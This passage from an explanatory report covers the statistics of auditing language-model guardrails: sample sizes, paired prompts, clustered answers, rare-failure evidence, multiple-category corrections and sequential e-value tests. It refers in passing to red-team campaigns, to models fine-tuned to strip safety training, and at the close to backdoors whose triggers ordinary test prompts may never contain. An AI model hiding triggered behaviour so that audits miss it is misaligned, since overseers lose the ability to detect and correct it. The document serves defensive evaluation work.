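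It also helps to save several answers to each of a wide range of prompts before the developer retires a version, but this can't cover requests nobody has thought of yet.

### How many prompts the test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ = 5% to p₂ = 7%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With different prompts in each period, the number needed per period is about

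n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 independent prompts per period. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take nearly four times as many.

Sending the same prompts to both versions reduces this number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models on each question instead of comparing their averages, because some questions are hard for both models and that shared difficulty then cancels out. For a guardrail, the only prompts that contribute to the difference are those on which one version fails and the other doesn't. If b is the share that fails only on the new version and c the share that fails only on the old one, then

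n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose 3% of prompts fail on both versions, 4% only on the new one and 2% only on the old one. The failure rates are again 5% and 7%, but the auditor needs only about 1,170 prompts. If 5% fail on both, 2% only on the new version and none only on the old one, about 385 are enough. Pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed if a prompt's result on one version doesn't help predict its result on the other.

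Pairing each prompt's results helps compare the two systems, but the auditor can't pair May prompts with July prompts because they are different requests. A study that has to detect a 2-point effect of either kind therefore still needs about 2,200 prompts from each month. Detecting the 12% pattern takes fewer, because the new system's extra failures on new prompts come to 4 points. If a prompt's results on the two systems have a correlation of 0.5, about 640 prompts from each month would be enough.

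The auditor can also ask for several answers to each prompt. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Beyond a certain point, more answers barely help, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The auditor should average the answers to each prompt before analyzing the results, since ten answers to one prompt aren't ten independent observations.

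Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness so that each prompt always gets the same answer, because this changes the behaviour under test. For example, a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in five could look safe if the model always gave its most likely answer.

Small tests can miss large changes. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest difference Kaplan's method could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Fine-tuning one model on correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate on these requests from 87% to 79%, and the test couldn't distinguish this drop from noise. Most of the noise came from the models and only 2% to 16% from the judge, so adding questions would reduce it more than making the judge more consistent.

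Kaplan states how large a change a test could have missed by using the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If the interval for the change in the failure rate runs from −0.5 to +1.4 points, the auditor can report that the rate changed by no more than 1.4 points in either direction.

### Answers from the same conversation

The sample sizes above assume independent prompts, but answers from one conversation tend to fail or hold together. If n answers come in groups of m, and answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

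n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. Suppose the auditor has 5,000 answers from 100 conversations of 50 answers each, with a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the sample is worth about 320 independent answers, far short of 2,200.

Longer conversations would hardly help. If the auditor collected 500 answers from each of the same 100 conversations, the 50,000 answers would give about as much information as 330 independent answers. Adding 100 more conversations of 50 answers each to the original set would double the original figure to about 640.

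On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages. Ignoring the grouping would have made the confidence interval about a third of its proper width.

The same applies to several conversations by one user, or several rewordings of one request. One remedy is resampling whole groups when calculating the confidence interval, as Kaplan does with sets of paraphrases. In a paired test, the relevant correlation is between the differences from one version to the other. This may be lower than the correlation between the answers, since a conversation that is hard for both versions adds nothing to the difference.

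### When failures are rare

For the most dangerous kinds of request, a test may produce no harmful answers at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the true failure rate is either a higher value p₁ or a lower value p₀. The ratio of the chances of a clean result under the two is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

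where n is the number of independent trials. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. An auditor who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards.

The same clean result is strong evidence when failures are more common. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. For pairs where the lower rate is half the higher one, the table gives the number of clean results needed to cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of their starting value.

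| Higher rate | Prompts needed, all with safe answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 |

A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass a 520-prompt test without a single failure 59% of the time. The clean result does show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on prompts like these is no higher than 0.57%. Kaur recommends publishing such upper limits, which require no extra data.

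These calculations require independent trials. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten rewordings, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be worth about 274 independent prompts, and the ratio would rise from 0.77 to roughly 0.87. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in this formula is only an approximation. A campaign in which a tester bases each attempt on the last counts as one trial, however many messages it contains.

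Kaur's example of unclear units is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can work out the share of prompts that led to such a response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

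Besides running more prompts, an auditor can get stronger evidence by choosing a test whose results differ more between weak and strong guardrails. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks weak guardrails 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the guardrail is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead breaks strong guardrails 85% of the time, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. These are Kaur's illustrative figures, and the real rates are difficult to estimate. To estimate the rate for weak guardrails, the auditor has to run the campaign on a system known to be weak, such as a deliberately weakened copy. Estimating the rate for strong guardrails requires a system known to be strong, which is harder to find.

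Replaying real traffic allows much larger samples, but they can still miss rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. To measure such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this in the estimate. This works only if the auditor knows roughly which conversations are risky.

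### Testing many categories

An auditor may also want to know which kinds of request changed. Suppose the auditor tests 52 categories separately, each at the 5% level, and no guardrail has changed. Each round would produce an average of 52 × 0.05, or 2.6, false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 93%. A monthly audit would produce about 31 false alarms a year.

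*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison the user ran, including any they might not have planned to report. Both start by ranking the p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/52, the next with 0.05/51, and so on, flagging categories until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/52 and flags every category up to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories, which is a weaker guarantee.

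Suppose the three smallest of the 52 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0025, and the rest are above 0.1. Holm's method flags only the first category, because 0.0012 is above 0.05/51, or 0.00098. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all three, because 0.0025 is below 3 × 0.05/52, or 0.0029. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an auditor who will investigate every flagged category, while Holm's method is safer if the auditor plans to publish each one as a finding.

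Correcting for multiple comparisons makes each test less powerful. To detect a rise from 5% to 7% in any one of the 52 categories at the strictest Holm threshold, the auditor needs about 4,800 prompts per category in each period, instead of 2,200 without the correction. The auditor can use fewer prompts by naming one main comparison in advance, treating the category results as exploratory, and using new prompts to retest any category that looks suspicious.

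### Checking results as they arrive

Checking one comparison repeatedly causes the same problem. Suppose the auditor adds a new batch of prompts every week and tests all the data so far at the 5% level. If the system never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm after ten equal batches is about 19%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value requires a sample size fixed in advance, so peeking at the results invalidates it.

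An alternative is the e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bets are fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use this idea to monitor language models. Their test sends each prompt to the old and the new version and scores both answers. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each pair of scores multiplies that wealth by

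1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)

where φ is a betting rule fixed before the new answers arrive. The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate.

For a guardrail, a simple rule would set φ to 0.15 for a safe answer and −0.15 for a harmful one. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by 1.3 if only the new version fails, multiplied by 0.7 if only the old version fails, and unchanged if both give the same result. When the versions are equally strong, each is equally likely to be the only one that fails, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bettor can't expect to gain.

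Suppose 18 prompts have failed only on the new version and five only on the old one. Wealth is then 1.3¹⁸ × 0.7⁵, or 18.9. One more failure on only the new version raises it to 24.6, which is above 20, so the test triggers an alarm. If nothing had changed, the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor looked or when the test stopped.

This rule would take roughly 900 prompts on average to raise an alarm at the rates in the pairing example, where 4% of prompts fail only on the new version and 2% only on the old one. The fixed test needs 1,170, but the sequential test can take much longer in an unlucky run. Its speed also depends on choosing a sensible bet. Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on earlier batches to learn the betting rule, so the auditor doesn't have to know what kind of change to expect, but an alarm can then mean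 that the system improved.

Experiments on toxicity tested the method with three open models and versions of each fine-tuned to remove the safety training. Even for the altered versions closest to the originals, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% when the test compared each original model with itself. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes, for example by using the difference that appears when the same model runs with other sampling settings.

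E-values also simplify tests of many categories. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* notes that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another, so it needs no further correction. But a change in a single category can still be hard to detect. If only one of 52 categories changed and the bettor lost everything on the others, wealth in that category would have to reach 1,040 to bring the average to 20. An alarm based on the average also doesn't identify the category that caused it.

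The sequential test needs the old version's answers to every prompt, so it has the same problem as the replay once that version is gone. Richter and colleagues also say that it isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, because ordinary test prompts may never contain the trigger.
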